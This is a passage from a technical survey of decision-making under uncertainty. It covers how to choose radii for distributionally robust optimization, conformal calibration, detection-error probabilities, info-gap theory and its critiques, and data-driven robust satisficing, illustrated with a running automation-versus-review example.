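The method also undervalues robustness because it compares only average losses. In the running example, candidate KL radii of 0, 0.1 and 0.4 lead to full automation, partial review and full review. On held-out training data, where 5% of cases are unfamiliar, the average losses are 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, so cross-validation selects a radius of zero. It selects a positive radius only when doing so reduces average loss, for instance by preventing a flexible model from fitting noise. Gotoh and colleagues argue that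 such gains are not assured and are usually small. They add that a designer who also allowed optimistic decisions, which minimize the best-case loss near the data, could always reduce average loss on new data. Cross-validation might then favour a decision that is more sensitive to errors than the one ordinary training would produce.

Choosing the radius is also harder when the uncertainty set depends on context. A shop may want the distribution of demand given today's weather and prices, but have no past days with exactly those conditions to test a radius on. Kannan, Bayraksan and Luedtke (2020), in *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information*, fit a regression and add its past errors to today's prediction to get a nominal distribution for today. They warn that the usual methods may not find the best radius in this setting, and they developed three alternatives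 that led to better decisions in their experiments.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration provides a coverage guarantee by using errors on earlier tasks. In Guo's version, a task is a complete decision problem with its own data and true distribution. The method works as follows:

1. On one group of tasks, train a model to predict how far the nominal distribution is from the true one, using features such as the sample size and the volatility of the data.
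2. On a separate group of T calibration tasks, subtract the predicted distance from the actual distance.
3. Sort the T differences and take the one in position k, where k is (T + 1)(1 − β) rounded up and β is the accepted probability of failure.
4. For a new task, add this difference to the predicted distance, and use the result as the radius.

The guarantee requires the new task to be exchangeable with the calibration tasks, which means every ordering of them is equally likely. The new task's difference is then equally likely to have any of the T + 1 possible ranks, so the radius is large enough with probability at least 1 − β. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration tasks. With fewer, k exceeds T and the method returns an infinite radius.

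Guo tested this on 25,000 simulated stock-ordering tasks. The balls contained the true distribution in 95.5% of them, though coverage ranged from 84.4% to 98.3% depending on the demand distribution and sample size. The calibrated radii didn't improve the orders. Average regret was 1.22, compared with 0.68 for balls centred on the raw data, which had only 91.1% coverage. This difference came entirely from the centres of the balls, since the radius does not affect the best order in this problem.

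When a ball is centred on a fitted model, the radius has to cover the model's error. If the designer represents the model by simulated scenarios, the radius also has to cover the error from using a finite number of them. At a fixed radius, Guo's coverage was 87.5% with as many scenarios as observations and 94.2% with ten times as many. If the model has the wrong form, its error never vanishes, so the required radius never shrinks to zero. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, remove this lower limit on the radius by using held-out errors to move and reshape the ball.

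Outside simulations, nobody knows a task's true distribution, so step 2 needs a substitute for the actual distance. If the substitute is smaller than that distance with probability γ, the guarantee weakens from 1 − β to 1 − β − γ.

Conformal methods can bound individual losses without using a distance between distributions. If a designer takes the largest of 59 independent observed losses as a threshold, then with 95% confidence at most 5% of future losses from the same source will exceed it. Reducing the 5% to 1% takes 299 observations. This guarantee holds for any distribution, but it doesn't bound the average loss, because losses above the threshold can be any size.

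### Frontiers of average loss against sensitivity

Gotoh and colleagues object to fixing a confidence level in advance, because 95% has no particular connection to good performance. They recommend comparing what each radius costs with what it achieves. Their method starts from the approximation

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal U_r}E_P[\text{loss}]\;\approx\;E_{\hat P}[\text{loss}]+g(r)\,S$$

where S is the decision's worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which its expected loss rises as the set starts to grow. The function g depends on the shape of the set. For a chi-squared ball, as defined in the running example, S is the standard deviation of the loss and g(r) is √r. The designer solves the problem for many radii, plots the average loss and sensitivity of each solution, and picks a point on the resulting curve.

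| Arrangement | Average loss | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 0.5 | 2.18 |
| Partial review | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| Full review | 2.0 | 0 |

Moving from automation to partial review reduces sensitivity by 1.31 and adds 0.5 to the loss, a reduction of 2.6 per unit of added loss. Moving from partial to full review reduces sensitivity by only 0.87 per unit. A designer might therefore stop at partial review, which has the lowest worst-case loss for chi-squared radii between about 0.15 and 1.3.

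For small radii, the solutions are close to the best available trade-offs between average loss and sensitivity. The method doesn't give the probability that a loss limit holds, and the designer still has to decide how much extra average loss to accept for lower sensitivity. The method can also show that robustness raises the average loss too much, as with the chi-squared ball in the stock-ordering example from Gotoh and colleagues. They suggest redesigning the system in such cases, for instance by letting the shop return unsold goods to the supplier.

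The sensitivity also describes only very small changes. Like Gotoh and colleagues' method for choosing a set's shape, it can miss dangers that do not appear in the data.

### Radii learned for each context

A single radius may be too large in calm conditions and too small in volatile ones. The ideal radius is the smallest that contains the true distribution with the required probability, given everything the designer can currently observe. Guo proves that no rule with smaller radii achieves this coverage in every context. Computing the ideal radius exactly requires the distribution of the nominal model's errors in each context, so designers have to approximate it.

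In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trains one neural network to predict seven scenarios for the next day's share returns and another to predict the radius. The training objective rewards good investment decisions and penalizes large radii. Its calibration term pushes the radius towards the 90th percentile of the forecast error in each context.

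In a test on 20 American shares over 515 trading days, the learned radius averaged 24, compared with 35 for the best fixed radius. Annual returns were similar, at 26.3% and 27.5%. But only 76% of forecast errors fell within the learned radius, well below the 90% target, because the other parts of the objective favoured smaller radii. Without the calibration term, that share fell to zero and the portfolio lost 10.6% a year. Even reaching 90% would not show that the ball contained the true distribution, because the measure compares the radius with the error in one day's forecast.

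The training procedure gives no coverage guarantee. A designer can add one by conformal calibration on separate data, but the guarantee holds only if the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Successive days in a changing market are generally not exchangeable.

### Why a vanishing radius does not cover shift

Coverage radii allow only for sampling error. Distribution shift does not shrink as the sample grows, so a radius that goes to zero with n eventually becomes smaller than any fixed shift.

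More data can therefore make a coverage-based set less suitable for deployment. In the running example, suppose that 1 of 20 training cases is unfamiliar. The exact 95% upper limit on q, the share of unfamiliar cases, is 0.216, and the worst-case rule chooses partial review. If instead 50 of 1,000 cases are unfamiliar, the limit falls to about 0.063 and the rule chooses automation. If q is 0.20 in deployment, the designer with 20 cases makes the better choice, but only because the small sample happened to require a margin wide enough to include 0.20.

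Keeping the radius fixed avoids this, but sampling error can't justify a radius as large as the running example needs. Kuhn and colleagues describe a result for balls based on the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped. With a fixed radius r and n observations, the probability that the loss limit fails through sampling error falls roughly like e^(−rn). In the running example, r has to be about 0.038 to make partial review the worst-case choice. With 1,000 observations, that gives a failure probability of about e^(−38), far smaller than anyone would ask for, so a designer who wants such a radius must be guarding against something else.

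Held-out data from the source can't supply the missing number. Suppose the training and held-out data have the same distribution in two cases, but nothing changes at deployment in the first and q rises to 0.40 in the second. Any procedure that uses only those data will produce the same radii with the same probabilities in both cases, so it can't reliably choose a small radius for the first and a large one for the second.

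*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* first calculates a threshold that allows for sampling error, then adds a separate margin for shift. This margin has to come from prior knowledge, additional validation data or the designer's judgement. Robust satisficing instead limits how fast the loss can grow with distance, so the designer doesn't have to specify a radius.

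### Distances between past periods and sites

Past shifts are the most direct evidence about the size of future ones. Suppose the designer has already run the system at 19 sites, and the share of unfamiliar cases never exceeded 0.16. If a new site is exchangeable with these, the probability that its share exceeds 0.16 is at most 1 in 20. The designer can then guard against every q up to 0.16, which leads to partial review. With only four earlier sites, the bound would be 1 in 5. The relevant sample size is the number of sites, so collecting more cases at each one hardly helps.

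*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo) also sets the radius from data, using investment data from 2007 to 2025. The method repeatedly takes a block of 126 trading days, measures how far the next 21 days are from what the block predicted, and uses these distances to set the current radius. With an added safety margin and a target of 95%, the radius covered the measured distance to the following month 94.0% of the time for 49 industry portfolios and 95.4% of the time for ten exchange-traded funds. In a separate check, the promised loss limits held 91.7% and 98.6% of the time, respectively, so the industry portfolios fell short of the target.

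These figures have no formal guarantee. Guo used 12 calibration periods, fewer than the 19 that ordinary conformal calibration needs, and consecutive periods are not exchangeable anyway. Measured distances also include sampling error. In 49 dimensions, two 21-day samples from the same distribution would still be far apart, so part of the apparent shift may be noise. A designer can reduce this problem by measuring changes in a few important quantities, such as q, instead of the whole distribution.

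The method fails when the next shift is unlike the earlier ones. In a simulation where Guo set radii to achieve 95% coverage, actual coverage was 94.7% in conditions similar to the calibration tasks but 76.2% when a context variable took higher values than any seen before. Coverage was 19.4% when the prediction model had the wrong form.

If outcomes become known soon after each decision, the radius can adapt. In Guo's simulation of 1,500 steps with an abrupt change, a fixed conformal radius covered 59% of the steps and an adaptive one covered 95%. The adaptive radius still took 123 steps to recover after the change, so it offers little protection against a shift whose first few cases are catastrophic.

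### Detection-error probabilities

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who adapted robust control methods to economic policy, size their sets by asking which alternative models the data could not easily have ruled out. For a given radius, let P be the worst-case distribution. An analyst who considers P and the nominal distribution P̂ equally likely in advance sees n observations and picks whichever gives them the higher likelihood. The detection-error probability is the chance of picking wrongly:

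$$p=\tfrac12\Pr(\text{analyst picks }P\mid\hat P\text{ is true})+\tfrac12\Pr(\text{analyst picks }\hat P\mid P\text{ is true})$$

When the radius is zero, the two distributions are identical and p is one half. As the radius grows, they become easier to tell apart and p falls. The designer chooses a minimum value for p, such as 10%, and uses the largest radius that meets it. For small departures, p is roughly Φ(−√(nr/2)), where r is the KL divergence and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. A p of 10% therefore corresponds to a radius of about 3.3/n.

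In the running example, with a nominal q of 0.05 and p set at 10%, the limits are as follows.

| Observations | Largest q in the set | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.23 | Partial review |
| 100 | 0.12 | Full automation |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | Full automation |
| 100,000 | 0.052 | Full automation |

A detection-error probability is easier to interpret than a KL radius. It lets the designer exclude alternatives that the data clearly contradict and keep those that would have been hard to detect. The method suits a planner who fears that the nominal model has been slightly wrong all along, the concern behind Hansen and Sargent's work.

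Future shift is a different problem, because a change that hasn't happened yet isn't reflected in past data, however many observations there are. The set also shrinks as n grows, as coverage-based sets do. With 100,000 training cases, it excludes a q of 0.06, even though q could reach 0.20 next month.

The same calculation is more useful for shift if n counts deployment cases instead of training cases. Suppose staff check 100 randomly chosen cases in the first week and can tell which are unfamiliar. If q has risen above 0.12, they will probably notice that week. The designer could then choose an arrangement that is acceptable for any q up to 0.12 and rely on the checks to reveal larger changes. This is safe only if the system can survive a week of losses at a much higher q and the staff know how to recognize the harmful change.

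## Info-gap theory: fixing the target and measuring the tolerable error

In info-gap theory, the designer sets a target loss, the most they can accept, then works out how wrong the nominal model can be before each option misses that target. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion, developed the theory for decisions in which nobody can say how large the errors might be. It is a form of robust satisficing. Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean settling for a good enough outcome instead of searching for the best one.

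### Three components and two functions

An info-gap analysis has three components, which Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, sets out for an animal deciding where to feed. In the running example they are as follows:

- The system model gives each option's loss for every value of the uncertain quantity. Here that quantity is q, the share of unfamiliar cases, and the losses are 10q for full automation, 0.8 + 4q for partial review and 2 for full review.
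- The uncertainty model is a family of sets around the best estimate of q, which is 0.05:

$$\mathcal U(h)=\{q : |q-0.05|\le h,\; 0\le q\le 1\},\qquad h\ge 0$$

- The performance requirement is that the loss must not exceed a target τ.

The number h is the horizon of uncertainty. When h is zero, the set contains only the estimate, and the set for a larger h contains the set for any smaller h. The designer never chooses a value of h. The uncertain quantity can also be a probability distribution, and if the sets are KL balls, h is their radius.

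The robustness of an option x is the largest horizon at which it still meets the target everywhere in the set:

$$\hat h(x,\tau)=\max\Big\{h : \max_{q\in\mathcal U(h)}\text{loss}(x,q)\le\tau\Big\}$$

If an option misses the target even at the estimate, its robustness is zero. The designer picks the option with the highest robustness.

A second function, opportuneness, looks at errors that turn out well. It gives the smallest horizon at which a windfall, a loss as low as some ambitious figure ω, becomes possible:

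$$\hat\beta(x,\omega)=\min\Big\{h : \min_{q\in\mathcal U(h)}\text{loss}(x,q)\le\omega\Big\}$$

Lower values are better, because a smaller error is enough to make the windfall possible. If ω is 0.3, automation needs q to be 0.03, so its opportuneness is 0.02. Partial review can't achieve this windfall, because it loses 0.8 even if no unfamiliar cases arrive. Ben-Haim (2010) expects designers to rely mainly on robustness, since they are usually and rightly cautious.

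### Stricter targets leave less room for error

In the running example, automation meets the target if q is at most τ/10, and partial review meets it if q is at most (τ − 0.8)/4. Subtracting the estimate of 0.05 from each limit gives that option's robustness.

| Target loss | Full automation | Partial review | Full review | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | Full automation |
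| 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0 | Full automation |
| 1.33 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 | Tie |
| 1.6 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0 | Partial review |
| 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | No limit | Full review |

Robustness never rises as the target gets stricter. If an option's loss rises as soon as q does, its robustness is zero when the target equals the loss predicted by the nominal model. A designer who picks automation and counts on its predicted loss of 0.5 therefore has no margin for an increase in q. Full review is an exception because its loss is the same for every q.

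Plotting each option's robustness against the target shows that the curves for automation and partial review cross at 1.33. Automation's curve starts at a lower target because its nominal loss is lower. Partial review's curve is steeper, since relaxing the target by 0.1 adds 0.025 to its robustness but only 0.01 to automation's. Curves cross like this whenever one option looks better on the best estimate and another is less sensitive to errors in that estimate.

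The feeding problem has the same structure. In Ben-Haim's version, from *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (2011), an animal has one hour left to feed. Its present site reliably yields 1 calorie an hour. Another site should yield about 1.1, but that estimate could easily be off by 0.1 or more. If the animal needs 1.05 calories to survive the night, moving early is more robust, because the present site can't provide enough. If it needs only 0.9, staying longer is more robust, although moving early still has the higher expected yield.

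Ben-Haim also uses crossing curves to explain a version of Ellsberg's experiment. One urn holds 49 white and 51 black balls, and the other holds 100 white and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people bet on the first urn whether the winning colour is black or white. Suppose someone guesses that half the balls in the second urn are white and wants at least a 45% chance of winning. A bet on the first urn meets this target for either colour, but a bet on the second meets it only if the guess is off by no more than 5 percentage points. The second urn is the more robust choice only for a bet on white with a target between 49% and 50%.

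The choice therefore depends on the target, and the theory doesn't supply one. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of the theory, objects in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) that nobody can decide what is good enough without knowing how much robustness must be given up for it. A designer can read this from the curves before setting a target, but is then weighing loss against robustness, much like someone choosing a radius from a frontier of average loss against sensitivity. The method is simplest when the target comes from outside the analysis, such as a budget or a legal limit.

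### When the most robust option is the likeliest to succeed

A designer might care less about the size of the tolerable error than about the probability of meeting the target. Ben-Haim proves three "proxy theorems", which give conditions under which ranking options by tolerable error gives the same order as ranking them by probability of success. If those conditions hold, a designer can maximize the probability of success without knowing any probabilities.

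The simplest version applies to the running example. At a target of 1.6, automation succeeds if q is at most 0.16 and partial review succeeds if q is at most 0.20. Partial review is more robust because it tolerates a larger q. It is also at least as likely to succeed, whatever the distribution of q across possible deployments, because any q that is at most 0.16 is also at most 0.20. The theorem requires that the loss depend on a single number and move in only one direction as that number rises, and that the choice of option affect neither the sets nor the probabilities. It ranks the options but doesn't give the probability of success, which could be very small for all of them.

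The robustness ranking can fail if the choice affects q. Suppose automation makes the system fast enough to attract new kinds of users. With automation, q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.25, and with partial review, anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15. At a target of 1.2, automation has the higher robustness, 0.07 compared with 0.05. But its probability of success is only 0.07/0.20, or 35%, compared with 0.05/0.10, or 50%, for partial review.

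Another of the theorems covers cases like this if the designer can rescale the errors so that they have the same distribution under every option. Here, the designer would divide automation's errors by 0.20 and partial review's by 0.10. The rescaled robustness is 0.35 for automation and 0.50 for partial review, so robustness ranks the two options in the same order as the probabilities do. The designer has to know that errors are typically twice as large under automation, but doesn't need to know the shape of their distribution.

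In the most general of the three theorems, the two rankings agree exactly when the sets and the unknown probabilities are "coherent", which roughly means that the sets adjust for any effect the choice has on the probabilities. The designer can't easily check this without knowing the probabilities. Ben-Haim suggests that coherent sets become common through competition, because animals or firms whose sets happen to be coherent survive more often. This may help explain how animals feed, and Ben-Haim mentions a preliminary survey of 34 studies that seems to support the idea. It offers little help to someone deploying a new system for the first time, because there are no earlier survivors to copy.

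Many losses depend on several numbers, which Ben-Haim combines into a single quantity, such as an investor's total return on many assets. The distribution of that quantity usually depends on the option chosen, as when an investor who buys different assets faces a different distribution of returns. The theorem for choices that don't affect the probabilities therefore often no longer applies.

### Is it maximin in disguise?

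Ben-Haim's 2006 book describes info-gap theory as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, proves that it is a special case of maximin, the worst-case rule that Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s. The proof describes a game. The designer picks both an option x and a horizon h, and a hostile Nature then picks any q in 𝒰(h). The designer's payoff is h if the option meets the target and zero if it doesn't:

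$$\max_{x,\,h}\;\min_{q\in\mathcal U(h)}\; h\cdot \mathbf 1\big[\text{loss}(x,q)\le\tau\big]$$

The indicator **1** equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. With a target of 1.6, a designer who picks partial review and an h of 0.15 gets a payoff of 0.15. A designer who picks 0.16 instead gets a payoff of zero, because Nature sets q at 0.21 and the loss is 1.64, above the target. The best payoff in the game equals the info-gap robustness of the best option.

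Ben-Haim replies that the two methods can't be the same, because they can lead a designer with the same beliefs to different decisions. Suppose the designer believes that q could reach 0.20 but needs a loss of at most 1.2. Under the ordinary worst-case rule, the designer picks partial review, which loses at most 1.6, compared with 2.0 for automation. Neither option can guarantee 1.2 over that range. Under robust satisficing, the designer picks automation, which meets the target up to a q of 0.12, while partial review meets it only up to 0.10.

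This example shows a real difference, but it doesn't refute the proof. Ben-Haim compares info-gap theory with a rule that minimizes the worst-case loss at a fixed horizon. Sniedovich's game has a different payoff and lets the designer choose the horizon. In another of his 2010 reviews, Sniedovich argues that critics need only find some maximin model that always gives the same results as info-gap theory, and the game is one. Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe a robust satisficer as following maximin with a suitable horizon, and that software for one method can often solve the other. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether the theory should be called new.

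In this example, automation is the right choice if a loss of 1.21 is as bad as a loss of 2, as it might be for a firm that would go bankrupt in either case. If larger losses are worse, the method ignores a difference that matters, because automation loses 0.4 more than partial review when q is 0.20. A later, data-driven form of robust satisficing takes the size of the loss into account by measuring fragility, the rate at which losses can exceed the target as the error grows.

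### When the two methods agree

*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2011) gives the conditions under which info-gap theory and the ordinary worst-case rule choose the same option. The problem is to decide how many of 250 imported animals to test for a dangerous disease. Testing 10 animals costs 81,000 units, and the cost rises roughly with the square of the number tested. If any animal tests positive, officials cull the herd at a cost of 100,000. If an infected animal gets through, the outbreak costs 10 million. The probability that an animal is infected is unknown but small, so each uncertainty set contains every infection rate from zero to a bound h.

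| Target for expected loss | Most robust number of tests | Highest infection rate tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 | 0.021% |
| 1 million | 4 | 0.043% |
| 2 million | 6 | 0.091% |
| 3 million | 10 | 0.148% |
| 4 million | 13 | 0.216% |

A Bayesian analysis with an average infection rate of 0.16% also recommended testing 10 animals, at an expected loss of almost exactly 3 million. Troffaes and Gosling don't find the agreement surprising, because the two analyses assumed a similar amount of uncertainty.

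They then prove that, in general, info-gap theory with target τ and the worst-case rule with horizon h select the same options if τ = L*(h) and L* starts to rise immediately beyond h. Here L*(h) is the lowest worst-case expected loss that any option can achieve at horizon h. In the running example, L*(0.15) is 1.6, so a designer who sets a target of 1.6 and one who guards against every q up to 0.20 both choose partial review. In Ben-Haim's disputed case, the target doesn't match the horizon, because the target is 1.2 and L*(0.15) is 1.6.

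Each method can also miss a distinction that the other makes. At a target of 2, full review is the most robust option because it meets the target for every q. The worst-case rule with q limited to 0.30 ranks full and partial review equally, since both lose at most 2, even though partial review would miss the target if q rose any further. Conversely, if the worst-case losses of two options jump past the target at the same horizon, info-gap theory ranks the options as equally robust, even if one has a lower worst-case loss at every horizon.

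When the conditions hold, a designer can convert a target into a radius and back, so the choice between the methods depends on which number they can justify.

Troffaes and Gosling also compare info-gap theory with a less demanding rule, which rejects an option only if another has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set. If infection rates can go up to 0.148%, this rule permits any number of tests from 1 to 10. Info-gap theory leads to 10, the most cautious option. Stricter targets lead to smaller numbers of tests, all of which the rule also permits. The robustness curves can therefore help a designer explore the reasonable options, even if the designer doesn't accept the theory's way of choosing among them.

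### Robustness around a bad estimate

Sniedovich's more serious objection is that info-gap theory examines only the neighbourhood of the estimate. Robustness is the distance from the estimate to the nearest point of failure, and nothing beyond that point affects it. Sniedovich proves that enlarging the full range of possibilities doesn't change the result, as long as the range already extends a little past the nearest failure. In the running example, partial review has a robustness of 0.15 at a target of 1.6 whether the largest possible q is 0.25 or 1.

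Info-gap theory is meant for severe uncertainty, in which the estimate may be little more than a guess, but the plan it ranks as most robust can change with the estimate. Sniedovich illustrates this with an investor who splits money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust plan puts 60% in the first asset and tolerates an error of about 7.2. If the estimates are 20 and 20, the most robust plan is an even split, which tolerates an error of about 14.1. Under severe uncertainty, the investor has no good reason to trust either pair of estimates, and so no good reason to prefer either plan.

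In a later paper, *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (2010), Sniedovich equates info-gap robustness with the radius of stability, an established measure of the smallest disturbance that can push a system out of a safe state. His essay *Robust decision making in the face of severe uncertainty* argues that other fields use this measure only for small disturbances around a known operating point. He writes that judging a decision this way under severe uncertainty is like judging Australia's resilience by examining Melbourne.

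The essay describes two decisions that depend on an unknown number u, estimated at zero. One fails only in two short intervals near zero, and the other works only in a short interval around zero. For instance, suppose the first yields 1 + 6u² − 6|u|, the second yields 0.2 − 4u², and the designer needs a yield of at least zero. The first fails when |u| is between 0.21 and 0.79, and the second fails whenever |u| exceeds 0.22. The second ranks higher under info-gap theory because its nearest failure is slightly further from the estimate.

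This example also shows why the proxy theorems need a loss that only rises or only falls as the uncertain quantity increases. The 2020 lecture notes state a version for any loss that depends on a single number, which the example contradicts. If u is usually far from zero, the first decision is much more likely to succeed than the second, but less robust.

Ben-Haim answers that an info-gap model is a family of sets that usually expands without limit, not a single neighbourhood. He adds that the analysis doesn't assume the estimate is correct, but measures how wrong it can be before the decision stops working. This describes the method fairly but doesn't answer the objection, because each option's score still depends only on the first set in which it fails.

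How much this objection matters depends on the problem. In the running example, every loss rises with q or stays constant, so an option that misses the target at one value of q also misses it at every higher value. At a target of 1.6, partial review is the most robust option for any estimate of q below 0.20, so raising the estimate from 0.05 to 0.15 changes the robustness figure but not the ranking. The objection applies when an option can fail close to the estimate and work again further away, or when several quantities are uncertain and the nearest failure depends on the direction of the error.

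### Do the sets need no probabilities?

Ben-Haim rejects the suggestion that info-gap theory implicitly treats every value in a set as equally likely. A set doesn't specify how likely its members are, so it is compatible with infinitely many probability distributions and contains less information than any one of them, including the uniform distribution.

This is true of each set, but the designer also has to choose a target, an estimate and a way of measuring distance from the estimate. In the running example, the target alone determines the ranking, because any distance that grows as q rises puts the options in the same order. The designer can rank the options without saying how likely different values of q are, which is what the theory is meant to allow.

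When a second quantity is uncertain, the more robust option can depend on how the designer measures distance. Suppose unfamiliar cases could also become harder. Automation's loss on each of them would rise, but reviewers would keep the losses under partial review unchanged. The designer must now decide what increase in automation's loss on these cases counts as equal to a one-point rise in q. If a 1% increase counts as equal, automation's robustness at a target of 1.2 is 0.063, which is more than partial review's 0.05. If a 10% increase counts as equal, automation's robustness falls to 0.037, and partial review is more robust.

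Both calculations use the same system and the same target. To choose between the scales, the designer must judge which errors are comparable, and the natural reason to call two errors comparable is that they are about equally plausible. This judgement requires much less than a full probability distribution, but it is still about likelihood. Deciding whether a robustness of 0.15 is enough also requires a judgement about likelihood, because it depends on whether q could plausibly reach 0.20. Ben-Haim describes this decision as a value judgement, which it partly is.

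Some engineers have reintroduced probabilities. *Two-Stage Robust Optimal Operation of Distribution Networks* (2024), a study of electricity networks, notes that sets extending equally far in both directions suit only symmetric forecast errors. It instead shapes the sets by confidence level, so that they cover the most probable values first. *Robust Operation of Distribution Networks* (Xiong, Boskos and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach. It shows that its info-gap problem is equivalent to a family of ordinary robust optimization problems, one for each confidence level, and solves it by searching over those levels. This removes much of the arbitrariness in the distance, but it requires data on past forecast errors, which designers facing severe uncertainty may not have.

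### Robust satisficing as a norm

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad (2020) ask whether robust satisficing is a rational way to choose. They concentrate on Robust Decision Making, a method from the RAND Corporation, and set info-gap theory aside. Analysts using this method simulate many possible futures and look for a policy that performs acceptably in most of them. One study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies used 1,611 combinations of assumptions. The method is too new, and its consequences too distant, to have a track record, so Mogensen and Thorstad assess the reasons behind it.

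The main reason is that a policy that is best under one guess about the probabilities may be disastrous under others that fit the evidence equally well. Mogensen and Thorstad find this persuasive, and they think it also counts against maxmin expected utility, which ranks policies by how they do under the most pessimistic distribution. Under that rule, a policy that does well under all the moderate distributions can rank below one that does slightly better under the most extreme.

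This argument assumes that one policy can meaningfully be said to work in more futures than another. Counting futures requires a rule for weighting them, and weighting them equally looks very much like assigning them equal probabilities. Operations researchers noted in 1972 that an early robustness measure of this kind was equivalent to assigning equal probabilities. Supporters of the RAND method reject precise probabilities for such problems, so they can't easily accept this.

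The running example shows how much the counting rule can matter. RAND analysts usually judge a policy by its regret, the difference between its loss and the loss of the best option under the conditions that occur. Suppose regret of up to 0.3 is acceptable and q could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5.

| How the analyst spaces the values of q | Full automation acceptable | Partial review acceptable | Full review acceptable |
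|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 35% | 60% | 56% |
| Equal ratios | 74% | 38% | 20% |

Partial review is acceptable in the most futures when the values are spaced in equal steps, but automation is acceptable in the most when they are spaced by equal ratios, which place as many values between 0.01 and 0.02 as between 0.2 and 0.4. Both spacings are reasonable, and both involve assumptions about probability.

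Mogensen and Thorstad consider the reply that a rule for counting probability distributions isn't a probability if no single distribution is correct, because the distributions then aren't rival possibilities of which exactly one is true. They doubt that everyone will be convinced, since supporters of these methods often call the probabilities unknown, which suggests that there is a correct answer to know. The reply also fails when the analyst counts futures, because exactly one future will happen.

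Info-gap theory avoids this problem because it measures the distance to the nearest failure and doesn't count anything. For the same reason, it can be criticized for looking only near the estimate. A designer could answer this objection by measuring how much of the whole range of possibilities an option can handle, as Sniedovich suggests. But the designer would then need a rule for measuring that range, which would bring back the worry about hidden probabilities.

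The "satisficing" half of the norm needs a separate defence. Simon's argument was about when to stop searching for more options, because searching takes effort. Robust satisficing compares options that are already available, so his argument doesn't apply. Robust satisficing can also permit an option that is worse than another in every future. At a target of 2.5, for example, full review and a wasteful version of it that always loses 2.4 both have unlimited robustness. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as only a necessary condition, so that other considerations can decide between the options that meet it.

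They find a better defence of robust satisficing in voting theory. Each plausible distribution is like a voter. If voters name only their favourite policy, similar policies can split the vote. A carbon tax with 40% support loses to a mix of taxes and subsidies with 60%, but it wins if the mix is listed as two versions with 30% each. If voters can approve every policy they find acceptable, listing a second version doesn't hurt the mix. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, provided that "acceptable" means meeting a fixed standard. Regret doesn't provide a fixed standard, because adding an option can change the regret of all the others.

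This supports the fixed target used in info-gap theory over the regret measure that RAND analysts prefer. Mogensen and Thorstad add that a fixed standard suits catastrophes better, since a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it. But they don't conclude that robust satisficing is the right norm. Other voting systems also avoid some of the faults of naming a single favourite, and many don't require a threshold of acceptability.

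## Robust satisficing with data, compared with distributionally robust optimization

Info-gap robustness measures how far conditions can move before an option misses its target, but not how badly it misses after that. In *Robust Satisficing* (2023), the operations researchers Daniel Long, Melvyn Sim and Minglong Zhou proposed a data-driven model that also accounts for the size of the miss. The designer still sets a target loss, and the model picks the decision whose expected loss can rise above that target most slowly as the deployment distribution moves away from the nominal one.

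### Fragility

For a target τ, the model solves

$$\min_{x,\;k\ge 0}\;k\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_P[\text{loss}(x,Z)]-\tau\;\le\;k\,d(P,\hat P)\quad\text{for every }P$$

The fragility of a decision x is the smallest k that satisfies the constraint. The constraint covers every possible distribution, so the designer doesn't set a radius. Under the nominal distribution the distance is zero, so the decision has to meet the target. Under any other distribution its loss may exceed the target, but by no more than k times that distribution's distance from the nominal one.

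Most work on the model uses the Wasserstein distance. With the KL divergence, any distribution that adds new cases would be infinitely far away, and the constraint would put no limit on its loss. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, show that the Wasserstein version needs no search through distributions. It is enough to check that

$$E_{\hat P}\Big[\max_z\{\text{loss}(x,z)-k\,d(z,\hat Z)\}\Big]\le\tau$$

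The calculation replaces each training case with whichever case has the highest loss after subtracting k for each unit of distance between the two. In the running example, suppose familiar and unfamiliar cases are one unit apart, so that the distance from the training distribution is |q − 0.05|, and suppose the target is 1.2. Under full automation, a familiar case replaced by an unfamiliar one contributes 10 − k, and an unfamiliar case stays as it is and contributes 10. The average is 0.95(10 − k) + 0.5, which equals 1.2 when k is about 9.26.

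| Target loss | Fragility of full automation | Fragility of partial review | Fragility of full review | Least fragile | Info-gap choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.68 | Misses target | Misses target | Full automation | Full automation |
| 1.2 | 9.26 | 3.79 | Misses target | Partial review | Full automation |
| 1.6 | 8.84 | 3.37 | Misses target | Partial review | Partial review |
| 2.0 | 8.42 | 2.95 | 0 | Full review | Full review |

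At a target of 1.2, info-gap theory selects automation because it meets the target up to a slightly higher q than partial review does. Fragility favours partial review because partial review's loss grows more slowly beyond that point. At a q of 0.30, partial review loses 2.0 per case and automation loses 3.0. Fragility therefore suits a firm that can survive missing the target by a little but not by a lot.

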